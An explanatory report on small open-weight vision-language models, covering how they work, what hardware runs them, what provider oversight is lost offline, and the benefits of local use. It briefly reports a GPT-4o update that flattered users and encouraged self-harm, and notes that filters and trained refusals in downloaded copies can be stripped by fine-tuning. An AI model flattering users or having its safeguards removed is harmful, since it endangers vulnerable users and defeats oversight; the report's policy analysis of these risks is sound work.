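# Small vision-language models with open weights: who can run them, and what oversight remains

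## What a small vision-language model is, and what changes when its weights are public

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Someone can show it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a road sign in a foreign language and ask what it means. Like other neural networks, it consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on examples. A model usually has billions (B) of parameters. The largest models need a data centre, but a small one runs at useful speed on a phone, a laptop, or a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card.

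Many developers of small models publish the weights for anyone to download. Liquid AI introduced a typical one in its August 2026 announcement, *LFM2.5-VL-3B*. The model has 3.1B parameters, takes up about 3 GB of memory, and writes 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a high-end Samsung phone. Once people have downloaded the weights, they need nothing more from Liquid AI, and the company cannot see how they use the model.

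### From a photograph to an answer

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of two cats on a sofa, 512 pixels on each side, and ask what the cats look like. Most such models process the two inputs with a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the design that Liquid AI's newer model follows. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, a developer's conversion of that model for Apple computers, gives the dimensions.

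The software first cuts the photograph into 1,024 patches, in a grid of 32 by 32. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers. The vision encoder, a network of about 400 million parameters, relates the patches to one another over 27 layers and turns each into 1,152 numbers. These numbers describe the patch in its surroundings, so a patch of striped fur on a cat's back gets different numbers from a patch of striped cushion.

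The language model cannot use those numbers directly because its tokens have a different format. The projector merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 256, and converts each of these into 2,048 numbers, the same width as a text token. Liquid AI's developers found that this fourfold reduction saved a good deal of memory and computation and reduced accuracy only slightly.

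The language model now receives a single sequence of 256 image tokens and the question's tokens. It predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 128,000, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. On a similar picture, the person who did the conversion got "two cats on a pink couch" from a 450-million-parameter model in the same family, while the 3B model described the size and coat of each cat.

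A photograph straight from a phone is bigger than 512 pixels a side, so the software cuts it into two to ten tiles of that size. It can also add a shrunken copy of the whole photograph, for a total of up to 2,800 image tokens. Reading small print on a full page therefore takes about eleven times as many image tokens as processing a small picture.

The language model has 2.6B of the 3.1B parameters. A vision-language model is largely a text model that also accepts images, so people can use or misuse it in all the ways they could the text model alone.

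Some 2026 models have no separate encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12B version of Gemma 4 replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single matrix multiplication that has 35 million parameters, and the language model does the rest of the visual processing. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to take in text, sound and images without separate encoders.

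The encoder's contribution was unclear until Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) compared small models trained with and without one in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* They measured how well each model predicted the text that went with a picture, before and after scrambling the picture's patches. On scrambled pictures, the two designs did about equally well for five of six image types. The encoder's advantage came from using the arrangement of the patches, especially to read text. For digits in answers about documents, seeing the picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with an encoder, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points without one. Public encoder-free models trained at much larger scale, including Gemma 4 12B, had acquired most of this ability. The lack of an encoder therefore does not mean that a model reads text badly, and a regulation that defined vision-language models by their encoder would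 already miss some of them.

### Reading images is not generating them

Most vision-language models take in images but output only text, so they cannot draw pictures. Image generators are different models, commonly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A few models do both jobs. A course guide from the University of Virginia (2026) identifies DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, available with 1.5B or 7B parameters, as one such exception.

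Debates about misuse often confuse models that generate images with models that read them, and apply evidence about the first to the second. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is a grave problem with open image generators, but it isn't evidence that a model which describes photographs can produce such material. Models that read images can be misused in other ways, which depend on what someone can extract from a picture, and whoever releases such a model has to assess those misuses directly.

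### Open weights, open source and API access

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters. The developer may keep the training data and the training code private.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that "open source" has no settled meaning for AI. In software, it means that anyone may read, change and rebuild a program, but rebuilding a model would take its data and code as well as its weights. OpenAI instead uses "open-weight" for gpt-oss, a pair of text-only models it published in August 2025. The weights come with a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, and a usage policy that OpenAI can enforce only against users it can identify. The weights matter most for oversight because they are enough to run and change a model, whereas data and code mostly help outsiders study it.

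With API access, the model stays on its provider's servers. The user sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, but does not receive the weights. The same kind of software interface can also be used without a provider in control. Google's *Gemma 4 12B The Developer Guide* shows how to run that model as a server on one's own computer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A program written for a hosted model can then use the local copy, and the requests never leave the machine.

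### The provider's controls, and what becomes of them offline

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider runs, and the provider's controls all depend on that.

A provider can start by checking its customers' identities and reserving some capabilities for those it has vetted. With public weights, the nearest equivalent is a form on the download page. Only people who download from that page fill it in, and they can then pass the file on to others whom nobody has checked.

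Providers also keep logs. OpenAI stores API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, although approved customers can exclude most of their content. When a copy runs offline, a log exists only if the user keeps one, and it is stored on the user's own disk.

Filters check both the request and the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, separate models that detect particular kinds of violation in conversations. When a classifier flags a violation, Anthropic can steer the response with added instructions or stop it altogether. On its own products, the company also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. A developer can ship filters with open weights, and they help honest businesses that build on the model, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Copies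 of the weights do keep the refusals learned in training, but users can remove those too by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

Account bans have no offline counterpart, because there is no account to ban. Hosted providers use them on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the preceding half-year (Anthropic, 2026). These totals count bans but don't measure how much harm they prevented, and a banned user may open another account.

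Hosted and published models differ most in whether the developer can update or withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. OpenAI had acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights were out, it could neither add protections nor revoke access. Governments also lose the ability to cut off access. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all users outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company halted access, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*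 (2026) reported. The same order against a published model could stop new downloads from the developer's page but would leave every existing copy working.

Stopping downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends doing this and releasing a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner. The developer's loss of control can also benefit users. Solaiman and colleagues note that a local copy never changes and doesn't depend on an outside company, which matters to a researcher who has to repeat an experiment.

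Hosted controls are also imperfect. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. When a filter fails, a provider may still find the attempt in its logs, close the account and repair the filter, but the developer cannot do any of this for a copy that someone runs offline.

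### Why small models are a separate case

Large open-weight models can still be subject to oversight because few people have the hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes at least eight data-centre processors costing more than $200,000. Most people who want to use a model of that size must go through a company that hosts it, and that company can keep logs, apply filters and close accounts much as the developer would. Almost anyone with a recent laptop can run a small model without such a company, and many people can do so on a phone.

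The other reason is that a copy on a private device sends no data to anyone. Liquid AI advertises that its model runs "privately on your own device". A patient can ask about a photograph of a rash without sending it to someone else's server, and a person with a stolen identity card can have it read just as privately. No technical setting gives the patient this privacy while denying it to the person with the stolen card. Unless the user runs the copy as a server on the internet, where outsiders can scan for it, the developer has only download counts. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* put the total for the Gemma 4 family at 150 million downloads, which doesn't show how many people used the models or what they used them for.

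Small models are weaker than the best hosted ones, which counts against both reasons. Within the Gemma 4 family, scores on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, fall from 76.9 for the 31B model to 44.2 for E2B, the smallest. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but that estimate describes the best open models, many of which are far too large for a laptop.

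A small model's weakness offers some protection against misuse that requires expert reasoning, but very little against misuse that only requires reading. The model card for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* advises against using the model for highly technical questions about blueprints and recommends it for scanned documents, menus and road signs. Its scores are consistent with that advice, at 30.5 on MMMU-Pro and 91.1 on a test of questions about scanned documents. The protection also shrinks as small models improve. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8B parameters in total, scored 52.6 on MMMU-Pro, above the 49.7 of the previous generation's 27B model, though the newer model had the help of a written reasoning step.

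### The decisions, in order

Nobody can take back published weights, so before publishing, a developer has to consider the questions that might change its decision. The UK AI Security Institute stresses that there are many stages between a closed model and an open one, and a developer can pause at any of them to see how people use the model. A regulator judging a model already in circulation faces the same questions but cannot hold the weights back.

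1. Who can run the model, given its memory needs and its speed on ordinary devices?
2. What do people gain from having the weights that they would not get from an API?
3. Which misuses does the ability to read images make easier?
4. How much harm would the release add to what people can already do with existing tools? This is its marginal risk.
5. What can the model do after a user has altered it?
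6. Which safeguards would survive in a downloaded copy, and should the release be full, staged or through an API only?
7. Which laws apply, and do their thresholds reach a model this small?
8. Who will look for misuse after publication, and what will they still be able to do about it?

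## Working out who can run a given model

Whether someone can run a model depends mainly on how much memory their device has and how fast the processor can read it. Anyone can estimate both requirements from a model's published specifications. The estimates are rough but good enough to distinguish a model that can run on a phone from one that needs a gaming computer.

### Memory

The weights usually take up most of the memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits. Quantisation rounds each of them to fewer bits, often 8 or 4, and the file shrinks in proportion. For the 3.1B parameters of LFM2.5-VL-3B, this gives:

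- 6.2 GB at 16 bits
- 3.1 GB at 8 bits
- about 1.5 GB at 4 bits

4-bit files are larger than the formula's estimate because they keep some parameters at higher precision and store the scaling factors needed to undo the rounding. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, a vision-language model released in August 2026 for home computers, has 29.6B parameters, about 1.8B of them in its vision encoder. At exactly 4 bits, the other 27.8B would take 13.9 GB. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers two compressed versions, of 16.8 GB (4.8 bits per parameter) and 19.7 GB (5.7 bits). The encoder is a separate 1.4 GB file, at about 6 bits per parameter. Adding a fifth to the 4-bit estimate therefore gives a more realistic minimum.

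The device also needs working memory. The software stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The size of this store varies widely between designs. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* puts it at 52 KiB per token for Muse Glimmer and 840 KiB for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B. At those rates, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 0.4 GB with Muse Glimmer and 7 GB with Gemma. Muse Glimmer needs less than this, because three quarters of its layers keep only the last 2,048 tokens.

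Image tokens use this memory too. Muse Glimmer can turn one picture into as many as 4,096 tokens, which take up about 0.2 GB, so a user who adds ten detailed photographs to a conversation may need another 2 GB. The software that runs the model also needs some memory.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, combined these items in August 2025 to find the largest model that fits on one consumer graphics card. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4-bit precision, 6.6 GiB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for software. The resulting limit was about 27B parameters for a card with 24 GB of memory and 40B for one with 32 GB.

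Muse Glimmer is over the 27B limit but still fits on a 24 GB card because its conversations take so little memory. Meta estimates that it needs about 19 GB with image input. LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, gives a minimum of 26 GB in its listing, *Muse Glimmer*. A computer with 24 GB is therefore enough by Meta's estimate but falls short of LM Studio's minimum.

For LFM2.5-VL-3B, Liquid AI reports "about 3 GB" without giving the precision. That could mean 8-bit weights with almost no room for anything else, or 4-bit weights of about 1.7 GB plus working memory. The sample code in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* loads the model at 16 bits, so anyone who copies it will need more than 6 GB.

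### Speed

To generate each token, the processor must read every weight the model uses for that token. When a device serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the maximum speed in tokens per second is roughly the memory bandwidth (the bytes the processor can read per second) divided by the bytes it reads per token.

In Meta's tests on a high-end laptop with an Apple M5 Max chip, the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer generated 26.6 tokens a second, so the machine was reading about 450 GB a second from memory. The chip's rated bandwidth is probably higher, since software rarely uses all of it.

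LFM2.5-VL-3B runs its vision encoder once per image, so each token of the answer requires only the language model's 2.6B parameters. At 4 bits, those take up about 1.4 GB. Dividing the memory bandwidth of 450 GB/s by 1.4 GB gives a ceiling of about 320 tokens a second. Liquid AI measured 228. The measured speed is lower because arithmetic and other fixed work take up a noticeable part of the roughly 4 milliseconds spent on each token.

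At 8 bits, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 170 tokens a second, well below the 228 that Liquid AI measured. To reach that speed, the laptop would have needed to read almost 600 GB a second, a third more than Meta achieved on the same chip. Liquid AI therefore probably tested a 4-bit copy. In that case, the reported 3 GB includes more than a gigabyte of working memory.

Liquid AI measured 20 tokens a second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, which is faster than most people read. That speed requires reading only 28 GB a second from memory. A flagship phone's memory is slower than a high-end laptop's but should manage more than that, so the processor, the software or heat probably also limited the speed. Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) shows how much such factors can matter. Its 4-bit model of 460 million parameters took 4.2 seconds to describe a picture in one sentence on a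 Galaxy S25 Ultra, but 0.7 seconds on an older iPhone 15.

Tokens per second also leave out the wait before the answer begins, while the model processes the image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the small models that Tether compared use between 64 and 1,088 image tokens. The models at the high end enlarge the picture before cutting it into tiles, which adds tokens but no detail. Tether's Flash version skips the enlargement and uses 64 tokens. On three Android phones, it began to answer about 20 times sooner than two similar models that use 1,088, and it needed 24% to 39% less memory. Its overall score fell only from 62.3 to 61.4, but it lost more on tests of reading text. Reading small print on a phone still takes more tokens and a longer wait.

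### What runs on which device

Several developers released vision-language models for consumer devices in the second half of 2026. The smallest here are Tether's, which Local Model Watch describes in *VisionPsy2* (2026). Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) presents six models of around 2B parameters, including one for vision. Gangwar's *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (2026) describes Gemma 4 12B, a laptop model released in June. The table shows the size of each model's weights, calculated with the simple formula, next to what the developers report.

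| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Reported memory | Reported device and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionPsy2-490M | 0.49B | 0.25 GB | not given | Galaxy S26+: answers in 2.9 seconds |
| VisionPsy2-850M | 0.85B | 0.4 GB | not given | Galaxy S26+: answers in under 4 seconds |
| LFM3 vision model | about 2B | 1 GB | about 1 GB for the text version | Liquid AI designed the family on phones, laptops and a Raspberry Pi 5 |
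| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 3.1B | 1.5 GB | about 3 GB | Galaxy S26 Ultra: 20 tokens a second; M5 Max laptop: 228 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 6 GB | laptop with at least 16 GB | speed not given |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 29.6B | 14.8 GB | about 19 GB with images | M5 Max laptop: 27 tokens a second; RTX 5090 graphics card: 75 |

Google's minimum for Gemma 4 12B is for a quantised copy, because the 16-bit weights alone would take 24 GB. Muse Glimmer's speeds are for the model on its own. Meta also supplies a small "drafter" model that proposes blocks of tokens for the main model to check. The drafter takes another 1.6 GB and raises the speed to 50 tokens a second on the laptop and 233 on the graphics card.

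The models at the top of the table are weaker, but how much weaker depends on the task. VisionPsy2-850M averages 69.3 over 26 image benchmarks, level with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that has more than twice as many parameters. The 490M version trails the larger one by 11.7 points on reasoning and knowledge but only by about 6 on visual perception. A phone with a few hundred megabytes to spare can therefore run a model that reads receipts and forms.

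### Why parameter count no longer defines "small"

The company Edge0 released Edge0-145B on November 12, 2026. The model has 145B parameters, almost five times as many as Muse Glimmer. At 4 bits each, its parameters would take more than 70 GB, but Edge0 (2026) reports that the model runs on a laptop with a peak of 29 GB of memory and generates more than 80 tokens a second.

It is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters divided into groups called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, so only about 10B parameters are active at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads around 5 GB per token, so generating 80 tokens a second requires reading about 400 GB a second, less than the M5 Max achieved with Muse Glimmer. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the same laptop would generate about six tokens a second. Edge0 also checks several candidate tokens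 at once, which further reduces the amount of data read.

Edge0's peak memory figure of 29 GB probably covers only part of the memory that the model occupies, because it cannot include the whole library of experts, about 40 GB, that Edge0 keeps in system memory. Edge0 also keeps the most frequently used experts in the graphics processor's memory and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on the laptop's solid-state drive. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) uses a 48 GB laptop as its example and notes that Edge0 does not specify the laptop it tested. The model may not run well on a 32 GB laptop.

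Edge0-145B is probably not a vision-language model. KIberblick calls it a language model, and Edge0 promotes it for coding, reasoning and agent tasks. The company advertises that the model "checks results visually" when it builds 3D scenes or games, but that does not establish that users can give it photographs. The method would still suit a vision-language model, since most of such a model's parameters are in its language model.

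Edge0 reports that its method also runs a 35B model on an iPhone 18 Pro Max at 37 tokens a second, using about 2.5 GB of memory. LFM2.5-VL-3B uses slightly more memory, though it has less than a tenth as many parameters. An 8B preview model from Edge0 has 4.2 GB of weights but needs only about 1 GB of memory, because the software fetches experts from storage as the model uses them.

A rule that exempted models below, say, 10B parameters on the assumption that only those run on phones would miss the 35B model. To judge who can run a model, an assessor needs its peak memory use on a named device, the number of parameters it uses per token, and its storage size. The total parameter count limits how much a model can learn but is a poor guide to the hardware it needs.

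### What quantisation costs in accuracy

Rounding the weights introduces small errors, so a quantised copy may answer less accurately than the original. Meta compared its compressed versions of Muse Glimmer with the full-precision model on 15 common benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 0.2% on average for the larger file and 1.0% for the smaller one.

These losses are small, but Meta gives no separate result for images. An average loss of 1% could also come from a 15% fall on one benchmark and no change on the other 14. Reading small print is a plausible weak point, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Muse Glimmer's results may not apply to a 3B model, because a smaller network has less redundancy to absorb the errors.

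Published scores for the smaller models don't show how much accuracy they lose when quantised to run on a phone. Liquid AI ran its image benchmarks in vLLM, software mostly used on servers, and reports no separate accuracy for the phone copy. Tether offers full-precision weights for what it calls reference quality and 4-bit files for phones, and it measured speed on the 4-bit files. Someone who combines a model's best accuracy score with its speed on a phone may therefore be describing two different copies. Until developers publish scores for both, the safest assumption is that 4-bit quantisation lowers a large model's accuracy by about 1% on average and a small model's possibly by more, and that its effect on reading text is unknown.

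### Running a model and fine-tuning it

Fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. For each parameter, the standard method stores a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient that indicates how the weight should change, and three 32-bit numbers that keep the updates accurate. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, compared with about half a byte for running a 4-bit copy. Fine-tuning LFM2.5-VL-3B this way would take about 50 GB, too much for any consumer graphics card, and Muse Glimmer would take more than 470 GB. The training examples take up further memory.

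Most hobbyists use a less demanding method called low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. The frozen weights of LFM2.5-VL-3B take 6.2 GB at 16 bits, which leaves plenty of room on a 24 GB card. Liquid AI says a single graphics processor is enough to fine-tune any of the LFM3 models.

Muse Glimmer is harder to fine-tune at home. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* that it would normally need over 55 GB. Meta's *muse glimmer* collection offers 16-bit weights for fine-tuning and compressed files for running the model. Owners of a single card can save memory by freezing the weights at 4 bits, or rent a larger processor for a few hours.

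The higher hardware requirement for fine-tuning therefore offers little protection. A fine-tuned model needs about as much memory to run as the original, so one person with suitable hardware can alter a model and publish a copy that everyone else can run on a phone. The risk of misuse depends on whether anyone can afford the fine-tuning, and many people can for models of this size.

### How quickly frontier abilities reach ordinary hardware

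A phone that runs a harmless small model today may run a far more capable successor within a year or two. Researchers estimate this delay by finding how long ago the best model, usually a closed one, matched today's best open model. The estimate depends on which open models they include and which abilities they test.

Only Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate directly concerns consumer hardware. Epoch AI compared the progress of the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card, an RTX 5090 that then cost under $2,500, with that of frontier models. On average, the open models lagged by about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, 6 months on a composite index, and 12 months in LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of these measures focuses on images.

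Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, has no newer estimate for consumer cards as of late October 2026, but published scores allow a rough check. Gemma 4 31B, which fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, came out in April 2026 and scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Frontier models reached that level in June and July 2025, nine or ten months earlier. That gap is consistent with a lag of 6 to 12 months, though it comes from a single test on which the best models had little room left to improve.

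Models that run on phones are further behind the frontier. Liquid AI reports 63.4% on the same test for LFM3-1.7B, the text model that fits in about 1 GB. In Epoch's data, frontier models passed that score in late 2024, almost two years before LFM3 came out.

Other estimates include open models of any size, many of which need a data centre. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the frontier by four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not clearly better. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The equivalent estimate in October 2025 was three months, so open models had not been catching up on this measure.

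Open models have narrowed the gap with the frontier in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate exercises, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it warns against applying its findings to other abilities. In October, Epoch AI found a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

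These results do not mean that a laptop will have the same hacking skills within seven months. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Adding that to AISI's estimate gives a delay of about two years between the frontier and a home computer. This is one speaker's forecast, but it shows that applying the four-month figure to small models would be misleading.

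Evidence about images is much more limited. Epoch AI tested how well models reason about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models of any size trailed by about seven months. There is no comparable estimate for image-reading models that run on phones.

Benchmarks may make all these delays look shorter than they are. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. The comparisons also leave out stronger models that the leading companies have not released. A small model can do well on reasoning and still have very little factual knowledge. LFM3-1.7B scored 63% on the science questions but answered only 7% correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of such knowledge.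 Liquid AI found that giving the model a search tool nearly doubled its score on another difficult exam, so a user with an internet connection can make up for part of this missing knowledge.

Test conditions can matter as much as the model. Gemma 4 E4B scored 52.6 on MMMU-Pro with written reasoning. Liquid AI, which turned reasoning off for every model it compared, got 32.6. How answers are marked has a smaller effect. One Qwen model scored 92.6 on questions about scanned documents in Liquid AI's tests and 95.8 in Tether's, which used another AI model to mark open-ended answers.

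Epoch's estimate for consumer cards, however, includes only models that fit entirely in the card's memory. It therefore leaves out designs like Edge0's, which could bring stronger models to the same hardware sooner.

### Memory prices and cheap phones

Models have been getting smaller, but the memory to run them has become more expensive for phone and computer makers because AI data centres are buying so many memory chips. The market researcher IDC forecasts that fewer phones will sell for under $200.

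The shortage will slow the spread of devices that can run models like LFM2.5-VL-3B. An app can use only part of a phone's memory, so a model that takes up 3 GB is impractical on many cheap phones. Models under 1B parameters are much less affected, and developers keep getting the same level of ability from smaller models. Liquid AI reports that LFM3-1.7B outperforms its previous text model, which had 2.6B parameters.

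Higher hardware prices may keep many people from buying a phone that can read documents offline, but someone who intends to misuse a model needs only one suitable machine and may already own it. An assessor should therefore lower the estimate of how many people will benefit from a release before lowering the estimate of how many could misuse it.

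## Weighing what wider access is worth

Supporters of open weights often say that publishing a model "democratises" AI. The word covers several goals, and publishing a model serves some of them much better than others. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four. Democratising use means letting more people use AI systems, and democratising development means letting more people help build them. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, and democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI.

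Being able to download the model helps most with use, because anyone with a suitable device can run it without an account, a payment card or permission. It also helps with development, because users can fine-tune the model even though few could train one from scratch. *Democratising AI*, from the Indian think tank ORF, stresses that people need resources and skills to build and adapt AI tools, which a download does not supply. A business that builds on the weights can keep its earnings without paying for each request, but it gets no share of the developer's profits.

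Releasing the weights hardly changes governance, since the developer alone decides whether to publish them. *Democratising AI* treats the first three goals as forms of wider access, and governance as the balancing of access against other things a society values. A high download count is therefore, at most, evidence of wider use. The benefit of that use has to be compared with what people would probably use otherwise, which for many is a cheap API.

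### Privacy

When people run a model on their own hardware, their photographs never reach a provider that could store them, leak them or hand them to a court. This matters most to lawyers, clinics and others who are not allowed to send clients' documents to an outside company. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) gives control over proprietary data as one reason businesses and researchers host open models themselves.

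Providers can promise not to keep customers' data, but they may have safety reasons to keep it. Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its Claude Fable 5 model so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs" with customers. People who run a model locally avoid this trade-off because they don't have to send their data to a provider.

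Open weights alone don't guarantee privacy. An app built around a local model can still upload photographs or include them in a cloud backup, so a firm with confidential files should block the app's network access. Local processing also gives privacy to whoever is using the phone, even if they are photographing somebody else's papers.

The other question is whether a small model reads documents well enough. If LFM2.5-VL-3B's score of 91.1 on questions about scanned documents means it has a 91.1% chance of reading any one field correctly, and mistakes are independent, it would get all five fields of a simple form right about 63% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on poor scans, which would leave more forms free of errors. Mistakes can still be hard to spot. Ge and colleagues showed that a model can guess many digits without seeing the page, so a misread figure may look plausible.

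A firm that is free to use a hosted service should test the hosted model and the small open one on the same few hundred documents and count the errors. A firm that isn't should compare the small model with its own staff.

### Use without a connection

A blind person may need a description of a street where their phone has no signal. *Small yet Assistive* (2026) presents Smol-VL-BLV, a 500-million-parameter model for blind and low-vision people. It runs entirely offline and takes up 450 MB, so it could fit on many phones that have no room for a 3-billion-parameter model.

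The developers first trained the small model to imitate a larger one. They then used group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several descriptions of the same picture and training favours those that score above the group's average. Descriptions scored higher for giving directions, distances and warnings about hazards. Such specialised training can make a model worse at ordinary description, so the developers added a short final stage to restore that ability.

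The finished model scored 19.3% higher than its baseline on spatial description and 14.8% higher on a social measure. Its score rose by 101.5% on OCR-Bench, which tests reading text in images, and its accuracy rose by 44.2% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. These gains are relative, so the baseline must have scored below half the maximum on OCR-Bench and below 70% on TextVQA. The percentages don't show how often the finished model is right or how it compares with a hosted one. *Small yet Assistive* describes large models' narration as high-quality and small models' narration, before this kind of training, as short on spatial detail and hazard awareness.

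*Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals* (2025) also argues for models that run on the user's own device, which usually have fewer than 2B parameters, but acknowledges that their output often lacks the precise, relevant detail that blind users need.

A model that scores better may not make anyone safer on the street. Kim, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* that existing automatic evaluators each lack something this task requires, such as close agreement with human judgement. They studied the preferences of blind and low-vision participants to build a better evaluator. Rewarding a model for mentioning distances can teach it to mention them more often without estimating them more accurately. A pedestrian told that the kerb is two metres away when it is one metre away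 would have been better off with no estimate.

Many blind users have a connection most of the time and can use a hosted model then. A local model also helps them when the signal drops or when they would rather not send a photograph to a company.

A rural clinic with a poor internet connection has a similar reason to want a local model. But good results on street scenes or receipts are weak evidence that a model can interpret X-rays or photos of skin lesions, where a wrong answer could delay treatment. The clinic would need to know how accurate the model is on its own kind of image, taken with its own equipment, and a clinician would need to check the answers.

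### Cost

Running a downloaded model costs almost nothing beyond the device and its electricity. Hosted models can be very cheap too, so the saving depends on how much someone uses the model.

Suppose a provider charged 20 cents per million tokens. A detailed photograph of a page takes up to 2,800 tokens in LFM2.5-VL-3B, so with a 200-token answer each query would use up to 3,000 tokens and cost up to 0.06 cents. Someone who photographed ten pages a day would pay at most about $2.20 a year. Saving that much wouldn't justify buying a better phone, but a person without a payment card, or in a country the provider doesn't serve, might still need to run the model locally.

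But a company that processes 10 million pages a year would pay $6,000 a year at the same rate, more than twice the 2025 price of a top gaming card. That workload is about one page every three seconds. LFM2.5-VL-3B writes 200 tokens in under a second on a high-end laptop, so one good graphics card could probably keep up. If the company ran the model itself, it would also have to pay for electricity and for someone to maintain the system.

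Open weights can also lower the price of hosted models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Some of the cheap APIs that compete with local models may therefore exist only because a developer published the weights. A developer could create similar competition by licensing an unpublished model to several hosts, but they would depend on the developer's continued consent.

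### Adaptation to a trade or a language

A general model may not cover a factory's part numbers or a language with few speakers. With the weights, a user can train the model on examples of either and keep both the examples and the trained model private. Smol-VL-BLV gives an example of such specialisation for images, but the clearest measurements come from text.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) tested nine open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice questions. The tasks included extracting email addresses, sorting messages by urgency and following rules. An answer counted only if the model gave the right letter in the required format. The best model, Qwen Coder 3B, scored 75.67%. Cersosimo then fine-tuned 4-bit copies of five of the models with a form of low-rank adaptation.

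| Model | Gain on 108 test questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | 26.85 points |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 25.92 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.44 points |
| SmolLM2 360M | 10.18 points |
| SmolLM2 135M | 5.55 points |

The smallest model's gain was only six questions, which might be chance. The larger gains are too big to be chance, but they probably overstate what a business should expect. A script generated all 1,085 questions from 158 basic ones, so each basic question has about seven versions. Cersosimo balanced the training and test sets by topic but did not keep all versions of a question in the same set, so most test questions probably had another version in the training set. An office might see similar gains if its forms all look alike, but would probably see smaller ones if its paperwork is varied.

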